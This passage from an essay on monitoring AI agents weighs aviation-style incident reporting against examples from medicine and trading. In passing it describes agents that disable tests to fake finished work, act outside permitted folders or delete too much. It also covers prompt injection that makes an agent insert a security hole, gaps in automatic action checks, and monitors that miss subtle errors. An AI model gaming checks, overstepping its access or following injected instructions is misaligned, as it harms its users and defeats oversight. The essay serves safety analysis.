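OpenAI does something similar for its own staff. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that a model reviews the agents' completed sessions, including their tool use and reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people. Unlike a fixed rule, the model can recognise behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent. Simple counts are easier to audit and to compare from month to month, so a company has good reason to use both counts and a model reviewer.

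The retailer's scheme would detect an agent that works outside its folders, deletes far too much or disables a test to make its work look finished. It would also detect the persistence behind many of Anthropic's 2026 incidents.

It would miss a subtle error in a file that the agent was allowed to edit. If the agent rounds every refund down by a penny and the tests don't check for this, the agent exceeds no limit. It would also miss an agent that deletes 19 files in each of 50 tasks, unless the team adds up deletions over longer periods.

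Deliberate attacks are harder still. The software developer Simon Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads, than about accidental damage, such as clearing a live database. A hidden instruction could make the retailer's agent add a security hole to the payment code using only permitted tools. Automatic checks on each action help, but according to figures Willison discussed in August 2026, Claude Code's auto mode would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

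The scheme also collects data only on the agent, not on the people around it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that the most serious failure may be the gradual loss of people's ability to notice and correct errors. If the retailer's engineers accept every change because the agent is usually right, the exceedance rates could stay flat while the company becomes less safe. The retailer could test for this by planting known errors in some proposed changes and counting how many the engineers catch.

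### Where harm depends on meaning

A nurse, a worried parent and someone planning suicide might all ask a chat assistant how much paracetamol is dangerous. The same answer could help the nurse, reassure the parent and be deadly for the person planning suicide. A limit on particular words or topics would flag all three conversations, and the information that distinguishes them may be in earlier messages or outside the chat.

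Another AI model can judge the meaning of a conversation, but this replaces a sensor's measurement with a model's judgment. A stuck accelerometer is easy to spot in a parked aircraft, but a judging model can be wrong in ways that only a careful human reader would notice. Its standards may also shift when the developer updates it.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) show in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* how hard it is to count this kind of harm from outside. They consider conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and ask in how many of these each year an AI system encourages the harm or fails to discourage it. This question uses the right denominator, conversations about self-harm rather than all conversations.

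The available data are far from enough to answer the question. A search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the twelve entries concerned individual people, so nearly all of the increase must come from the other six. Those were safety tests and broad accounts, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. A single company disclosure could therefore multiply the count even if chat assistants behaved as before.

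Software can monitor language if firm rules govern what people should say. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a program that checks radio exchanges against written procedures. Its developers replayed the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, using data reconstructed from the official investigation. At 21:34:56, one aircraft's collision-avoidance system commanded a climb while the crew was descending on the controller's instructions. The program flagged the conflict five seconds later, once the time allowed for a reaction had passed. International rules require crews to tell the controller about such a command, and the program also flagged that this crew never did.

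Unlike controllers and pilots, users of a chat assistant have no standard phrases or defined duties to reply, but a deployer can create some rules by narrowing the assistant's job. *Policy Cards* (2025) sets out machine-readable limits for an agent that sorts patients by urgency. A case is flagged if vital signs are missing, the confidence score is below 0.8 or intake takes more than 300 seconds, and a clinical board reviews the system every 14 days. The agent fails automatically if it issues a diagnosis or prescription by itself, or sorts a patient without having their vital signs.

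The rule on missing vital signs is as clear-cut as any in an airline's event library. The confidence score is less reliable, because a model can be confident and wrong. Deciding whether the agent has issued a diagnosis requires judgement, since "this could be appendicitis" might be a diagnosis or only a reason to call a doctor.

### The published case for and against

The argument for learning from aviation starts with the value of studying events that hurt nobody. In a hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a developer that studies only serious harm misses most of what it could learn. Aviation also has a long record of persuading people to report. Its confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that pilots don't have to report to their own regulator, has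 received more than two million reports since 1975.

Gailmard and colleagues add that event reports can reveal risks that no regulator thought to list, as the FDA's systems have done with device malfunctions, drug reactions and confusing instructions. They cite NHTSA's crash reports on automated vehicles as a precedent for AI, and recommend a narrow legal duty to report severe events, with voluntary reporting of other events.

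*Beyond Training* (2026) makes the most direct case for the aviation model. It treats aviation's record of each flight as the closest precedent for a record of each AI deployment. It also adopts a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to separate reporting from liability and have an independent body investigate. Without that separation, it warns, companies tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. The Cruise case supports the warning about companies, although immunity for honest reports would have to exclude false ones.

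Critics reply that aviation is a single industry with specialist investigators. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases cover many industries and have no comparable investigators. The AI Incident Database, for instance, includes both security robots that drove away homeless people and a helpline chatbot that gave diet advice to people with eating disorders. An engineer who fixes one learns little about the other. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still lists the scope of mandatory reporting as an open question and describes the analysis of AI incidents as being at an early stage.

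Wei and Heim also doubt that aviation's voluntary system would transfer to AI. When US railways copied it, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Their staff have virtually no unions to negotiate protection for people who report, whereas pilots' unions helped build some of aviation's programmes. A close relationship between developers and their regulator could lead the regulator to serve the industry.

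Khlaaf's work suggests a further objection. Parts such as valves fail at random, so engineers can estimate how often they will fail. Software fails systematically, and the same fault recurs until someone changes the design. An attacker who finds a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can use it thousands of times, so a low failure rate among ordinary users gives little assurance. Airlines don't face many people trying to make their aircraft exceed a limit.

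These objections apply most strongly to a shared reporting system for all of AI. They apply less to a company that monitors its own agent in a stated domain, because the company doesn't need its rivals' trust or categories that suit every industry. Similarly, British airlines were analysing their own flight data decades before national programmes began to pool such data. The objection about attackers applies in both settings, so exceedance counts can't replace security testing.

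### Medical devices and trading systems

Medical device regulation has several parts of the vehicle model that general-purpose AI lacks. The FDA authorises a device for a stated use, requires its manufacturer to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and can order a recall. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database because the law requires them to. But these reports are triggered by events and don't count how often doctors used the device without trouble, so they resemble the SGO more than flight data monitoring.

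The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs with a group of health systems, is a better match. It uses medical records that include vaccinated people who had no problems, so analysts can calculate rates. Gailmard and colleagues credit its continuous sequential analysis with detecting risks sooner. In this method, analysts retest the data as each batch arrives and require stronger evidence than they would for a single test, because each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm.

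A hospital could similarly check an AI's scan readings against later biopsies. But the results might take months to arrive, and patients whom the AI had cleared might never have a biopsy, so the hospital would be slowest to discover missed diseases, the AI's most dangerous errors.

Automated trading is probably the closest match, whether the software uses AI or simpler rules. Every order has a time, a size and a price, and a firm can see all its own orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers with direct access to a market to set credit and capital limits and block orders that would breach them. A firm can also count the orders that came close to a limit and divide by its total number of orders to get an exact exceedance rate.

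Staff still have to read automated warnings and act on them. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and that nobody had acted on them.

Trading data, like chat transcripts, are also weak evidence when an offence depends on intent. Spoofing is the illegal practice of placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can trade against them. An honest trader who has a change of mind may place and cancel the same orders, so investigators can't use a limit on order size or speed to distinguish the two, and have to infer intent from a longer pattern of trades.
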